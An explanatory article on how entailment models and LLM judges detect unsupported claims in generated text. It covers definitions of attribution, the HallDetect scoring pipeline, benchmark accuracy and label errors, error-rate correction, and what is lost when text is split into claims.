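# Why entailment checks do not catch every unsupported claim in model-generated text

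## What an entailment check does

Language models often write from a source, such as when they summarise an article, answer a question from retrieved documents or describe a table. Readers expect the source to support what the model writes, but sometimes parts of the text are unsupported, which researchers call hallucinations. An entailment check looks for these by giving a model the source and one statement from the generated text. The model then judges whether the source supports the statement. It may be a small classifier built for this purpose or a general language model prompted to do the task.

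The source is the text or data that the generated text should be based on, and the generator is the language model that wrote the generated text. A claim is a single statement in the generated text that can be supported or unsupported. It is supported if it appears in the source or follows from it.

Take a company that asks a language model to write up its customer complaints. The source has three sentences:

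> Complaints rose from 120 in April to 150 in May. The company changed its delivery contractor on 3 May. The support team lost two of its ten staff in April.

The generator writes:

> The company changed its delivery contractor on 3 May. Therefore complaints rose by 25%, from 120 to 150.

### Support and truth

A supported claim can be false. Suppose someone at the company miscounted and there were really 140 complaints in May. The claim that complaints rose to 150 is then wrong, but the source still supports it, so an entailment check should pass it. Conversely, the check should flag a correct fact that the generator adds from its training data if nothing in the source supports it.

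In *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021) turned this idea into a definition for human raters, which they called "attributable to identified sources". A statement *s* is attributable to a passage *P* if a generic hearer would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the sentence "According to *P*, *s*". They told raters to ignore whether the source was correct or trustworthy, and left that to a separate evaluation.

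The statement must first make sense on its own. A rater cannot test "He was 25 years old" before working out from the conversation that it refers to George Harrison at the release of his first solo album. The rater can then allow some inference. A passage that gives Harrison's birth date (February 1943) and the album's release date (November 1968) makes the age attributable, even though it never mentions the number 25. Other calculations are less clear. Running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films support the claim that the whole "Lord of the Rings" trilogy lasts 558 minutes, but only if the rater knows that these three films make up the trilogy and assumes that all the figures refer to the theatrical editions. Rashkin and colleagues list this among the difficult cases.

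Raters should reject a claim that adds even a small detail to the source. If a document says the New York subway opened in 1904, they should reject a claim that it opened in "late 1904". They should also reject claims that use misleading wording or leave out important context, even if every word has a counterpart in the source.

### Two meanings of entailment

In formal semantics, a text entails a claim if the claim is true in every circumstance in which the text is true. The source about the company entails the 25% rise in this strict sense, because complaints cannot go from 120 to 150 without rising by 25%.

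Language processing mostly uses a looser notion of entailment. *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge* (Dagan, Glickman and Magnini, 2006) described the first shared competition on the task and gave the definition that the field still cites. Under that definition, a text entails a hypothesis if people who read the text would typically conclude that the hypothesis is "most likely true", assuming ordinary background knowledge. In an entailment check, the text is the source and the hypothesis is the claim. An earlier wording, in PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), did not mention likelihood, but annotators were already instructed to accept very probable inferences.

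In one example, a news text reports that a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 killed a cardinal, and the claim is that he died in 1993. He could have survived until 1994, but no reasonable reader would think so, and the dataset labels the pair True. An engineer who wants a system to answer questions from news stories would agree with that label.

Other pairs with the same label are more troubling for anyone checking generated text. In one, the text dates the first settlements at Jakarta to "perhaps as early as" the fifth century, and the hypothesis drops the "perhaps". In another, the text reports a government claim that two out of three Americans are fat, and the hypothesis states the proportion as fact. Dagan and colleagues acknowledge that the entailment in both is uncertain. An editor would send back a summary with either change, and Rashkin and colleagues' raters should also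 reject both under their instruction about lost context. The looser definition accepts claims that a reader would find likely but the source does not state, including those that drop a hedge, omit an attribution or add a plausible cause.

People also disagree about when a claim counts as "most likely" true. Two annotators agreed on roughly 80% of the pairs written for the first competition in 2005. The organisers discarded the rest, then removed a further 13% that looked controversial, so the published benchmark contains fewer disputable cases than the text people check in practice.

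In *Defining Textual Entailment*, Korman, Mack and colleagues criticize the definition by Dagan and colleagues, under which a text entails a claim if a reader would infer that the claim is most probably true. Suppose the text states that John entered a raffle with a million tickets. A reader would infer that he most probably lost, so by this definition the text entails that he lost. But it doesn't, because the text leaves open who won. Korman and colleagues propose that a typical reader must be *justified* in inferring the claim itself, not just that it is probable. This rules out the raffle case, but someone still has to decide what counts as justified.

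They also show that adding text can remove an entailment. A passage ending "And the tree was happy" entails that the tree was happy, until the sentence "But not really" is added. This could not happen under strict entailment, because a claim that follows from one sentence also follows from any longer text that asserts that sentence. Under the looser notion, a verdict that is correct for a passage may be wrong for the whole source.

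The use of background knowledge needs a limit too, or every well-known fact would count as entailed by every text. In *The Seventh PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge*, Bentivogli, Clark and colleagues say that such knowledge may help the text entail the claim but must not entail it alone. By that rule, a source about delivery complaints does not entail that Paris is in France.

### From text to verdict

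Most checks on longer texts split the text into claims, select source passages for each claim, score each pair of passage and claim, and combine the scores into a verdict. This procedure assumes that a sentence is equivalent to the conjunction of smaller facts, as Eliav, Cattan and colleagues (2025) explain in *CLATTER*. The source therefore entails the sentence if it entails every one of those facts.

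People used to split sentences into claims by hand. For their 2011 dataset, Bentivogli and colleagues took a summary sentence about Martha Stewart, who was about to leave prison and seemed to have had a makeover on a magazine cover, and split it into four standalone claims: one about the prison, one about the cover, one about the makeover, and one about the makeover on the cover. They also replaced "prison" with the institution's full name, taken from the surrounding text. Language models now do the splitting, and they lose some information in the process. Some checks skip this step and treat each sentence as a claim.

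Sources can be long, so a check may compare the claim with only selected sentences. *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026) describes a check on scientific claims that retrieves the five most relevant sentences and pairs each with the claim. The model scores each pair separately, without seeing the other four sentences. Such a check could have trouble with Harrison's age, because his birth date is in one sentence and the album's release is in the next, and both are needed to work out that he was 25.

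To score a claim, an entailment model takes the passage as its premise and the claim as its hypothesis. It returns probabilities for entailment, contradiction, and neutral, which add up to one. Neutral means the passage neither supports the claim nor conflicts with it. Contradicted and neutral claims are both unsupported. For example, "Complaints fell in May" contradicts the company's source, while "The company changed its phone provider in May" is neutral.

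The rule for combining the scores determines how much one unsupported claim affects the result. Eliav and colleagues accept a text only if the source entails every part of it. *Faithful by Design* (2026), a study of clinical trial summaries, uses the share of sentences whose entailment probability exceeds 0.5. If the entailment model classifies every sentence correctly, a ten-sentence summary with one invented result would score 0.9 on this measure but fail under Eliav and colleagues' rule. Neither rule accounts for how the sentences fit together. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) point out in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* that fine-grained checks of this kind verify each claim independently.

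### HallDetect

*Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar, 2026) describes HallDetect, a system designed to run on a single consumer graphics card. It includes all four steps in a form simple enough to work through by hand.

First, a language model with seven to nine billion parameters extracts up to ten claims from each text. It is instructed to extract claims exactly as written, even if they seem implausible or contradictory, without correcting them or using outside knowledge. Otherwise it might fix an error, and the later steps would score a claim that the generator never made.

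HallDetect then splits the source into roughly equal groups of sentences at five scales: the whole document, halves, quarters, eighths and sixteenths. This gives at most 31 chunks, however long the document is. Support for a claim may be spread over several sentences, while a contradiction may be in just one, so the different chunk sizes are meant to make either clear in at least one chunk.

An entailment model, DeBERTa-v3-large, scores the claim against every chunk. For a claim $c$ and the set of chunks $K$, the score is

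$$\text{Score}(c) = \max_{k \in K} P(\text{entailment} \mid k, c) - \max_{k \in K} P(\text{contradiction} \mid k, c)$$

The highest entailment score and the highest contradiction score may come from different chunks of the source. A claim scores well if at least one chunk strongly supports it and none strongly contradicts it.

The last step takes the geometric mean of the scores, that is, the $n$-th root of the product of $n$ scores, and subtracts it from one:

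$$\text{FED} = 1 - \sqrt[n]{\text{Score}(c_1) \cdot \text{Score}(c_2) \cdots \text{Score}(c_n)}$$

FED stands for "Factuality Entailment Decomposition", and a higher value means a worse text. HallDetect flags a text if its FED is 0.5 or above. If even one claim scores zero or less, the rule sets the mean to zero and FED to 1.

Oukelmoun and colleagues illustrate this with an eight-sentence news story about a city council that approves a transit plan. The generated summary makes three claims. The first, that the council approved a $4.2 million plan to extend the light-rail line, is correct. With illustrative probabilities of 0.93 for entailment and 0.04 for contradiction, it scores 0.93 − 0.04 = 0.89. The second claim is that the mayor opposes the expansion, but in the story the mayor praises it and a council member votes against it. The highest entailment probability is 0.18 and the highest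 contradiction probability is 0.86, so the claim scores −0.68. The third claim is that the new stations will have underground parking, which the story never mentions. It scores 0.06 − 0.21 = −0.15, and the text fails with a FED of 1.

The parking claim's contradiction score of 0.21 comes from a sentence unrelated to parking, which states that the plan leaves bus routes unchanged. The designers say that a single confident contradiction flags the text, but a score slightly below zero also flags it. They expect claims that the source doesn't address to score near zero, and whether such a claim scores above or below zero may be close to chance.

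If an invented claim scores just above zero, whether HallDetect flags the text depends on how many other claims the text contains. Suppose the invented claim scores 0.05 and every other claim scores 0.9. With two other claims, the geometric mean is 0.34 and FED (one minus the mean) is 0.66, so HallDetect flags the text. With nine, the mean rises to 0.67 and FED falls to 0.33, so the text passes. A low score reduces a geometric mean more than it would an ordinary average, but enough well-supported claims can still raise the mean until the text passes.

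### Entailment models and judges

HallDetect uses DeBERTa-v3-large, a model with 435 million parameters, only to classify pairs of texts. The model learned to classify entailment from labelled examples, so its results depend indirectly on the people who labelled them and the definitions they used. The builder of a check can change the threshold but cannot easily make the model stricter about hedges.

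A judge is a general language model with a prompt that asks whether a claim has support. It can take the whole source at once and write out its reasons before the verdict, and the prompt can set the standard in ordinary words. *WinSyn* (2026), a pipeline for evaluating question-answering systems in companies, prints a typical prompt. In a single call, the judge breaks an answer into claims, searches the retrieved passages for evidence, labels each claim as supported, partially supported or unsupported, and computes

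$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{supported} + 0.5 \times \text{partially supported}}{\text{all claims}}$$

The *WinSyn* prompt defines the score as a measure of grounding in the evidence, not correctness. It also counts common knowledge and trivially true statements as supported, which contradicts the rule of Bentivogli and colleagues. An answer that adds that Paris is in France would not lose points under this prompt, but a check that followed their rule would flag the addition. Both policies are defensible, but two scores called "faithfulness" may measure different things.

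The prompts in *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) require the judge to quote the source, answer True or False, and give a confidence between 0 and 100. One of them also has the judge list reasons for and against the claim before it answers. The confidence figure resembles the probability from an entailment model, but the judge writes its figure as text, whereas an entailment model computes probabilities directly for every pair of source and claim.

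Eliav and colleagues note that developers often prefer general language models for their broad coverage of subjects and languages. These models take longer to run because they have to read the source and write an answer, while an entailment model needs only one short pass per pair. *An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (2026) compares the two directly on the same task. Each agreed with human labels on 84% of 56 pairs, and the final system kept the entailment model because it avoided a call to the larger model. Equal agreement on so few pairs does not show that the two models made the same mistakes.

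### Scoring the contractor text

The company's generated text splits into three claims. Because the source has only three sentences, HallDetect's five scales produce many repeats and only five different chunks: the whole source, the first two sentences together, and each sentence alone. Suppose the entailment model returns the following invented probabilities.

| Claim | Best entailment | Best contradiction | Score |
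|---|---|---|---|
| The company changed its delivery contractor on 3 May. | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| Complaints rose from 120 to 150. | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.95 |
| Complaints rose by 25%. | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.65 |

The contractor claim repeats the source word for word, and the claim with the two counts nearly does. The percentage requires a calculation, (150 − 120) / 120 = 0.25, which an entailment model may not do correctly, so that claim scores lower. The geometric mean of the three scores is about 0.85, so FED is 0.15 and the text passes. It would still pass if the percentage scored 0.14, but below about 0.13, HallDetect would flag the text even though every number in it is correct.

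A judge using the *WinSyn* prompt would score the text 1.0 if the judge did the arithmetic, or 0.83 if it rated the percentage as partially supported.

None of the three claims contains the word "therefore", which the text uses to assert that the change of contractor led to the rise in complaints. An extractor that copies very literally might keep the word at the start of a claim, but the sentence it refers back to would be missing. The source gives both events and their dates. It also records that the support team lost a fifth of its staff in April, but it does not attribute the complaints to either the new contractor or the staff loss. The text has passed the check, but the check has not tested whether the source supports the causal link.

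## How accurate the checks are

To measure a check, researchers run it on claims that people have already labelled as supported or unsupported. Sensitivity is the share of unsupported claims that the check flags, and specificity is the share of supported claims that it lets pass. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the two:

$$\text{balanced accuracy} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity}}{2}$$

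Plain accuracy can mislead when most claims are supported. If 95 claims out of 100 are supported, a check that passes every claim agrees with the labels 95% of the time. Its balanced accuracy is only 0.5, the same as a coin toss, which benchmarks usually report as 50 out of 100.

### Scores on labelled claims

*A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality* describes LLM-AggreFact, the main public benchmark for this task. The benchmark combines eleven datasets, mostly of claims from summaries and answers that language models wrote. Each item has a document, a claim and a yes-or-no label from expert annotators for whether the document supports the claim.

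The model nimble-v4-max had the best average on the leaderboard in November 2026, at 79.45. In *GauntletScore*, Hobbs and Hinson (2026) report 79.51 for a system they sell, which checks each claim with two or three models and counts a contradiction only if two of them agree. The 95% interval for their score is 78.5 to 80.5, so the two scores are effectively the same. Scores have changed little in a year, since *HalluGuard* (2025) already listed 77.6 for Qwen3-32B, a general language model.

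The average covers very different datasets. GauntletScore scores 90.6 on REVEAL, whose claims are steps in chains of reasoning, and 60.0 on ExpertQA, whose claims come from answers to experts' questions. No leading system scores above 61 on ExpertQA. On AggreFact-CNN, where the claims are news summaries of several sentences, GauntletScore catches 33 of the 57 unsupported claims, which gives it the best score on the leaderboard for this dataset. One of its component models alone catches 21.

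Checkers with similar average scores can also make different mistakes. Across the eleven datasets, GauntletScore has a sensitivity of 77% and a specificity of 82%, while that component model has 67% and 89%. Their balanced accuracies differ by less than two points, but the component model misses 33% of unsupported claims and GauntletScore misses 23%. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (do Rosario and Atef, 2026) reports the same pattern on 495 claims from the benchmark. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 73.8 and a much cheaper model, Jev, scored 73.3, but GPT-6 Astra accepted 14% of the unsupported claims as supported and Jev accepted 23%.

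The same version of Jev scores 78.7 on the public leaderboard. The test by do Rosario and Atef used its own prompt and a different part of the data, with 45 claims from each dataset. One of those samples had only four unsupported claims. The two scores for the same model differ by five points, which suggests that a lead of one or two points between models means little.

Entailment models' scores can fall far more when the data changes. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested a model trained on dialogue. On a scale where guessing gives about 0.5, it scored 0.83 on one set of dialogues and 0.49 on another.

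### Two smaller comparisons

*DocScope* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports much closer agreement between judges and people. The benchmark tests whether models can answer questions about long PDF documents and cite the evidence. Annotators wrote short reference facts, such as "Ward A has an overall score of 65%", and a judge decides whether the evidence a model cited from the right page supports each fact. The best judge, Qwen3.6-Plus, matched the majority human label on 95.4% of items, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.88.

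Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_e$ is about 0.62, because most items had the same label. The judge therefore achieved 88% of the possible improvement over chance. Four other judges, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, had kappas between 0.77 and 0.79. Feng and colleagues chose the best judge using the same items on which they report its kappa, so its lead would probably shrink a little on new ones. They also use it in a cheaper mode that checks several facts per call, which lowers its kappa to 0.83.

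These items are easier than most of LLM-AggreFact because the facts are short and often name a single number or label, and the judge does not have to search a long document. Even so, the annotators often disagreed. Their Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.61. The judge's agreement with their majority vote can be higher than that because the vote removes some of the individual annotators' mistakes.

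*An Agentic Approach with Evidence-Grounded Verification for Multimodal Emotion Reasoning in Conversation* (October 2026) tested less factual claims, about how a speaker feels, against observations of the speaker's face, voice and words. Someone has to decide, for example, whether a furrowed brow and a rising pitch support "the speaker appears frustrated". The entailment model and the judge each agreed with people on 84% of the pairs (47 of 56), with a 95% interval of about 72% to 91%. This figure doesn't correct for chance agreement, so a check that passed every pair would score the same if 47 of them were supported.

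### Claims that people label differently

All these scores depend on the human label being correct, but people often disagree about whether a source supports a claim. Much of the disagreement concerns background knowledge. Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, give an example in which the document says that Jack Nicklaus became the youngest person to wear a green jacket in 1963, and the summary says that he became the youngest winner of the Masters Tournament. A golf fan who knows that the Masters winner gets a green jacket would call the claim supported, but someone else might not. Rashkin and colleagues' test depends on what a "generic hearer" would affirm, but it doesn't specify whether this hearer would know about the jacket.

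Ding and colleagues gave such cases a separate label. Let $D$ be the document and $E$ all other knowledge about the world. A sentence is faithful if $D$ entails it and contradicting if $D$ entails its negation. If $D$ entails neither, the sentence is "Out-Dependent" when $D$ and $E$ together entail it and "Fabricated" when they do not. Annotators who chose Out-Dependent had to cite a reliable web page for the missing knowledge.

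Two annotators applied these labels to 2,044 sentences from 412 summaries. They labelled 76% faithful, 14% unfaithful and 8% Out-Dependent, and the rest were ambiguous or stated no fact. In GPT-5's summaries, about 6% of sentences were unfaithful and 15% were Out-Dependent or ambiguous. Two readers who agree on which sentences are unfaithful could therefore report very different error rates for GPT-5, depending on whether they also count Out-Dependent and ambiguous sentences as errors.

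Ding and colleagues then removed the disputed sentences and tested checks on the rest. DeepSeek-R1 did best, with a balanced accuracy of 78.6. GPT-5 scored 75.4 and caught 58% of the unfaithful sentences. MiniCheck 7B, a model trained for this task, caught 28%. A method built on a DeBERTa-v3-large entailment model, the type that HallDetect uses, scored 46.8, which is worse than chance. Disputed labels cannot explain all of these misses, because the annotators had already set aside the sentences they considered disputable. GPT-5's score may overstate its accuracy, because it was one of five models used to choose sentences for another human review when their answers disagreed with the labels.

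An older benchmark, *FaithBench* (2024), shows how much scores depend on which items researchers select. Bao, Li and colleagues chose passages whose summaries five popular detectors often disagreed about. The best detector, GPT-4-Turbo, reached a balanced accuracy of 58%. Because the cases were deliberately hard, this score is a poor guide to how often 2024 models made errors on ordinary text.

The FaithBench annotators, about half of whom had published on hallucination, also found these cases hard. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.75 on clearly consistent and clearly unacceptable summaries, but 0.58 when borderline summaries were included as a separate category. Both figures were measured after the annotators had discussed their disagreements. Before the discussion, agreement was sometimes no better than chance.

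Human annotators still make errors after training. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), annotators labelled individual sentences and received detailed feedback on their systematic errors. After two rounds of training, a single annotator was correct about 77% of the time, and when two annotators agreed on a label, it was correct 89% of the time.

### Wrong labels in the benchmarks

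Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, audited 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks, including all eleven datasets in LLM-AggreFact. They had four language models check every item and kept those where at least one model disagreed with the human label. Of these, they kept only the items where all three judges approved the disagreeing model's reasoning, which left 344 for people to inspect.

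The original label was wrong in 117 of them, 159 were ambiguous, and only 68 were clear errors by the model. The ambiguous items included a claim that gives 1,000 where the document has 1,000.3, and one that depends on knowing that "Red Devils" means Manchester United.

Of the 1,749 items, 6.7% have wrong labels and 9.1% are ambiguous. Seo and colleagues warn against applying these rates to the full benchmarks. They had already used a language model to remove unverifiable statements, about 42% of the original examples, and had balanced the two labels. Their method also finds a wrong label only if at least one model disagrees with it. If the models and the annotator made the same mistake, the label stayed, so the cleaned data probably overstates the models' accuracy somewhat.

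Cleaning the labels raised Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 76.0 to 86.0 on macro F1, a measure that gives the two labels equal weight, and OpenAI's o1 from 72.7 to 85.4. MiniCheck 7B gained less and fell from second place to fifth among nine models.

AggreFact-CNN's labels changed the most. Of the 47 sampled claims labeled "unsupported", about a third turned out to be supported, and the annotators set aside others as ambiguous. If the rest of that dataset is similar, even a perfect check would seem to miss a third of the unsupported claims. Some of the 24 claims that GauntletScore missed may have been supported.

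Annotators also miss real errors, and a check that catches one is scored as wrong under the original labels. *Retromorphic Testing with Hierarchical Verification for Hallucination Detection in RAG* (2026) compares the original labels of RAGTruth, the largest dataset in LLM-AggreFact, with a refined set. The two differ in 1,546 cases, and in 676 of these the original annotators had marked no error. For example, one source describes an illness that affected 95 passengers and five crew, 100 people in total. The model wrote "100 passengers and 5 crew", and the original annotators did not mark the error. Of the 3,540 passages newly marked in the refined set, 17.5% present an inference as a fact.

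When a check scores 79, some of the lost points come from bad labels and some from claims that reasonable people would label differently, so the score does not mean that the check gets 21% of clear cases wrong. But Ding and colleagues found that good checks also miss many plain errors.

### A document with 100 claims

Suppose a document has 100 claims, five of them unsupported, and a check has a sensitivity and a specificity of 0.8 each, close to the best averages on LLM-AggreFact. It flags 0.8 × 5 = 4 of the unsupported claims and 0.2 × 95 = 19 of the supported ones. The other 77 claims pass, and one of them is unsupported.

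The check reduces the share of unsupported claims from 5% in the whole document to 1.3% in the text that passes. An editor who reads only the 23 flagged claims finds four of the five errors, with less than a quarter of the work of checking every claim.

However, 19 of those 23 flags are false alarms, and an editor who sees too many false alarms may stop taking flags seriously. If misses are independent, the check has a $0.8^5$, or about 33%, chance of catching all five errors, so about two in three such documents keep at least one unsupported claim. The check may tend to miss errors of the same kind together, which would change that figure.

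The table shows the same calculation using sensitivities and specificities from Hobbs and Hinson and from Ding and colleagues. The first two are averages over LLM-AggreFact, and the last two come from the summaries in the Gray Zone study, excluding the disputed sentences.

| Check | Sensitivity | Specificity | Unsupported claims flagged (of 5) | Supported claims flagged (of 95) | Unsupported share of what passes | Chance of catching all five |
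|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.80 | 0.80 | 4.0 | 19.0 | 1.3% | 33% |
| GauntletScore | 0.77 | 0.82 | 3.9 | 17.2 | 1.4% | 27% |
| One of its component models | 0.67 | 0.89 | 3.3 | 10.4 | 1.9% | 13% |
| GPT-5 | 0.58 | 0.93 | 2.9 | 6.9 | 2.3% | 7% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.19 | 0.996 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 4.1% | 0.02% |

DeepSeek-V3 rarely raises false alarms, but it leaves the document almost unchanged. The best row depends on how much a missed error matters compared with a few minutes of an editor's time.

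The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common errors are. In the Gray Zone study, about one in six sentences was unfaithful, and 59% of GPT-5's flags were correct. In the document above, only one claim in twenty is unsupported, so with the same sensitivity and specificity, about 30% of GPT-5's flags would be correct. As generators make fewer errors, a larger share of flags will be false alarms unless specificity improves too.

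### Correcting a reported error rate

Developers often report the share of claims that a check flags as if it were the generator's error rate. In the example, that would give 23% when the true rate is 5%. If the check's sensitivity and specificity are known, simple algebra removes the bias.

Let $u$ be the true share of unsupported claims, $f$ the share that the check flags, $s$ its sensitivity and $c$ its specificity. Flags come from unsupported claims that the check catches and supported claims that it wrongly rejects:

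$$f = s\,u + (1 - c)(1 - u)$$

Solving for $u$ gives

$$u = \frac{f + c - 1}{s + c - 1}$$

For the document above, the formula gives (0.23 + 0.8 − 1) / (0.8 + 0.8 − 1) = 0.05, the true rate. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the same derivation for the share of correct answers. Statisticians call the formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after a 1978 paper on estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test.

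Nobody knows $s$ and $c$ exactly, and small errors in them can greatly change the estimated share of unsupported claims. If the true specificity were 0.82, the same 23% flag rate would mean that 8% of claims are unsupported. If it were 0.78, the share would be under 2%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, therefore estimate both rates from a calibration set, a sample that people and the judge have both labelled, and include that uncertainty in the result. (Their "sensitivity" is the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, which corresponds to specificity here.) With $n$ checked claims, and $m_u$ unsupported and $m_s$ supported claims in the calibration set, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

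$$\frac{\dfrac{f(1-f)}{n} + u^2\,\dfrac{s(1-s)}{m_u} + (1-u)^2\,\dfrac{c(1-c)}{m_s}}{(s + c - 1)^2}$$

Checking more claims shrinks only the first term. When few claims are unsupported, the last term dominates, so most of the human effort should go into labelling supported claims. Even with 1,000 labelled supported claims and an unlimited number of checked claims, the estimate of 5% would have a margin of error of about four percentage points either way. That is precise enough to show that the raw figure of 23% is far too high, but not to distinguish a generator with 4% unsupported claims from one with 6%.

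The denominator, $s + c - 1$, is zero for a check that does no better than chance, and the formula magnifies every error more as the denominator shrinks. GauntletScore's denominator is 0.81 on REVEAL but 0.20 on ExpertQA, so a developer cannot take sensitivity and specificity from a benchmark and apply them to other text.

Even changing the generator can make the correction inaccurate. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested judges on two models' answers to exam questions. In biology, the correction's denominator for one judge was 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B and 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B. Using one model's calibration for both produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. In simulations where the judge was weak and its denominators for the two models differed enough, the corrected comparison was further from the truth than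 the uncorrected one.

Fiedler found another method, PPI++, more stable with weak judges. It starts from the share of unsupported claims in a human-labelled sample of the generator's own text, $u_{\text{lab}}$, and uses the check only to adjust it:

$$u = u_{\text{lab}} + \lambda\,(f_{\text{all}} - f_{\text{lab}})$$

Here $f_{\text{all}}$ and $f_{\text{lab}}$ are the shares that the check flags in all the text and in the labelled sample, and $\lambda$ is a weight chosen to reduce the variance. The formula does not divide by a small number, but every generator needs its own labelled sample. Both methods estimate how many claims the human annotators would call unsupported. If the annotators accept claims like the one about the green jacket, the corrected error rate will not count them.

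## What is lost when text is split into claims

Splitting the contractor text into three claims removed the word "therefore" before any model could check it. Splitting can also separate a pronoun from the noun it refers to, drop the condition on a prediction, or lose the order of events.

Researchers accept these losses because checking a long text as a whole can miss an unsupported claim. Suppose a 250-word summary makes ten claims and one is invented. Most of the summary matches the source, so a model that scores it as one unit may accept it. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) reports this error in its own system, where the verifier sometimes accepted an unsplit statement on evidence for only some of its parts.

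Checking each claim separately gives an invented claim its own verdict, so a flag shows the editor where to look. Each verdict is also easier to reach, because a short claim can often be checked against only one or two source sentences. *CREDENCE* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Kamoi and colleagues in which splitting text into fine-grained claims improved checks by entailment models.

### What a short claim leaves out

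If the claim "They reduce emissions" is taken out of a passage about aviation fuels, a checker cannot tell what "they" refers to. Many systems therefore have a language model rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone. However, *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) found that VeriScore, a method that extracts self-contained sentences, sometimes added details that the original text did not contain.

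Conditions are also easy to lose. *VERIFACT* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model wrote that the price of gold could drop by 20–50% or more if demand for gold jewellery disappeared. SAFE, a checking method from 2024, extracted the price drop as a claim without the condition. A source that predicts a similar drop for some other reason would support the extracted claim but not the original sentence.

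A lost qualifier can also make a supported claim look wrong. One sentence in the TriQua study gives France's population in 2026 as 64.5 million, excluding the overseas departments. Some methods reduce sentences to triples (a subject, a relation and an object), and one triple from this sentence is "France, has population of, 64.5 million". A source that counts the overseas departments gives a higher figure, so it seems to contradict the triple even though it is compatible with the original sentence.

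Liu, Zhang and colleagues measured how common such losses are by having four annotators examine 451 claims that SAFE had extracted from model-written answers. About 13% were incomplete. Of the incomplete claims, 51% lacked a condition, 38% had an ambiguous reference and 6% made a comparison without naming what they compared, so resolving pronouns and names would have fixed fewer than half.

The annotators also counted relations that appeared in the answer but in none of the extracted claims. These were relations of time, such as one event following another, and relations in which one statement gives a reason or condition for another. On average, each answer had 24.5 extracted claims and 1.24 missing relations.

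### Recovering missing conditions and relations

VeriFact adds a repair step to SAFE. Three language models check each extracted claim, and if any of them flags it as incomplete, a model rewrites it with the missing context. To find missing relations, a program finds the longest stretch of text that each claim shares with the answer and marks it as covered. The models then check whether the remaining words express a relation that no claim includes, such as "due to". If they do, a model writes a new claim that states it.

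The three models together found 89% of the incomplete claims and 85% of the missing relations that people had marked. They also raised many false alarms, but Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue that these matter little because a claim can remain correct after an unnecessary rewrite.

VeriFact tested its repair on answers chosen because SAFE often produced incomplete claims or missed relations when splitting them. GPT-4o rated 57% of SAFE's claims incomplete, but only 23% of VeriFact's. The average number of missing relations fell from 1.22 to 0.76 per answer. GPT-4o was also one of the three models that guided the repair, which could have favoured VeriFact, but a version without GPT-4o did almost as well, with 26% incomplete claims and the same number of missing relations.

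A method called VERIFY missed only 0.51 relations per answer without any such repair. It extracts fewer, longer claims, so more of the relations stay within a single claim.

When people rewrote incomplete claims by hand to add the missing context and checked them again against web pages, about a quarter received a different verdict. Far fewer claims were supported, and more were contradicted. The missing context had therefore made the generators look more accurate than they were.

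The repair needs several model calls per answer, which may make it too slow and expensive for real-time use. It also depends on finding leftover words, and there may be none if a text suggests a relation only through the order of its sentences.

### How claim size changes the verdict

Liu, Thoma and Rettinger compared claims of different sizes on the cleaned benchmark from Seo and colleagues' audit. They used two Qwen3.5 models, each of which split the claims and checked the parts. The results are F1 scores out of 100, which combine precision and recall.

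| What the model checks | Larger model (397B) | Smaller model (122B) |
|---|---|---|
| The whole claim | 86.2 | 87.6 |
| Triples with qualifiers such as dates | 85.9 | 83.5 |
| Self-contained sentences | 83.6 | 82.5 |
| Plain triples | 81.1 | 81.5 |

Both models did best when they checked the whole claim. One reason is the rule that a split claim fails if any of its parts fails. Suppose a supported claim has four parts, and the check passes each one 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, all four pass only $0.95^4$, or about 81%, of the time. TriQua did lose most of its accuracy by rejecting supported claims, and *DecMetrics* (2025) reports a slight drop under the same rule.

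The comparison favours whole claims because they are short and the benchmark supplies the evidence for each one. When a system has to search for evidence, smaller claims may find better passages. Some of TriQua's apparent errors came from wrong or ambiguous labels.

Plain triples can also distort the text. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger had two judges test whether extracted claims followed from their source answers. On a set of long answers about varied and often abstract subjects, 7–9% of plain triples failed, compared with about 2% of triples with qualifiers.

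The way a claim is divided can matter more than the number of parts. Dey and Collomosse (2026), in *The Warrant Gap*, tested a method that splits each claim into fixed slots for who, what, when, where, why and how. On short claims from the FEVER benchmark, the model Gemma2-9B was correct 88.7% of the time when it checked each claim directly, 61.1% when it used the slots, and 93.3% when the claims were split into single facts without fixed slots. A smaller model, Qwen3-4B, also lost over 20 percentage points with the slots but only one with single facts.

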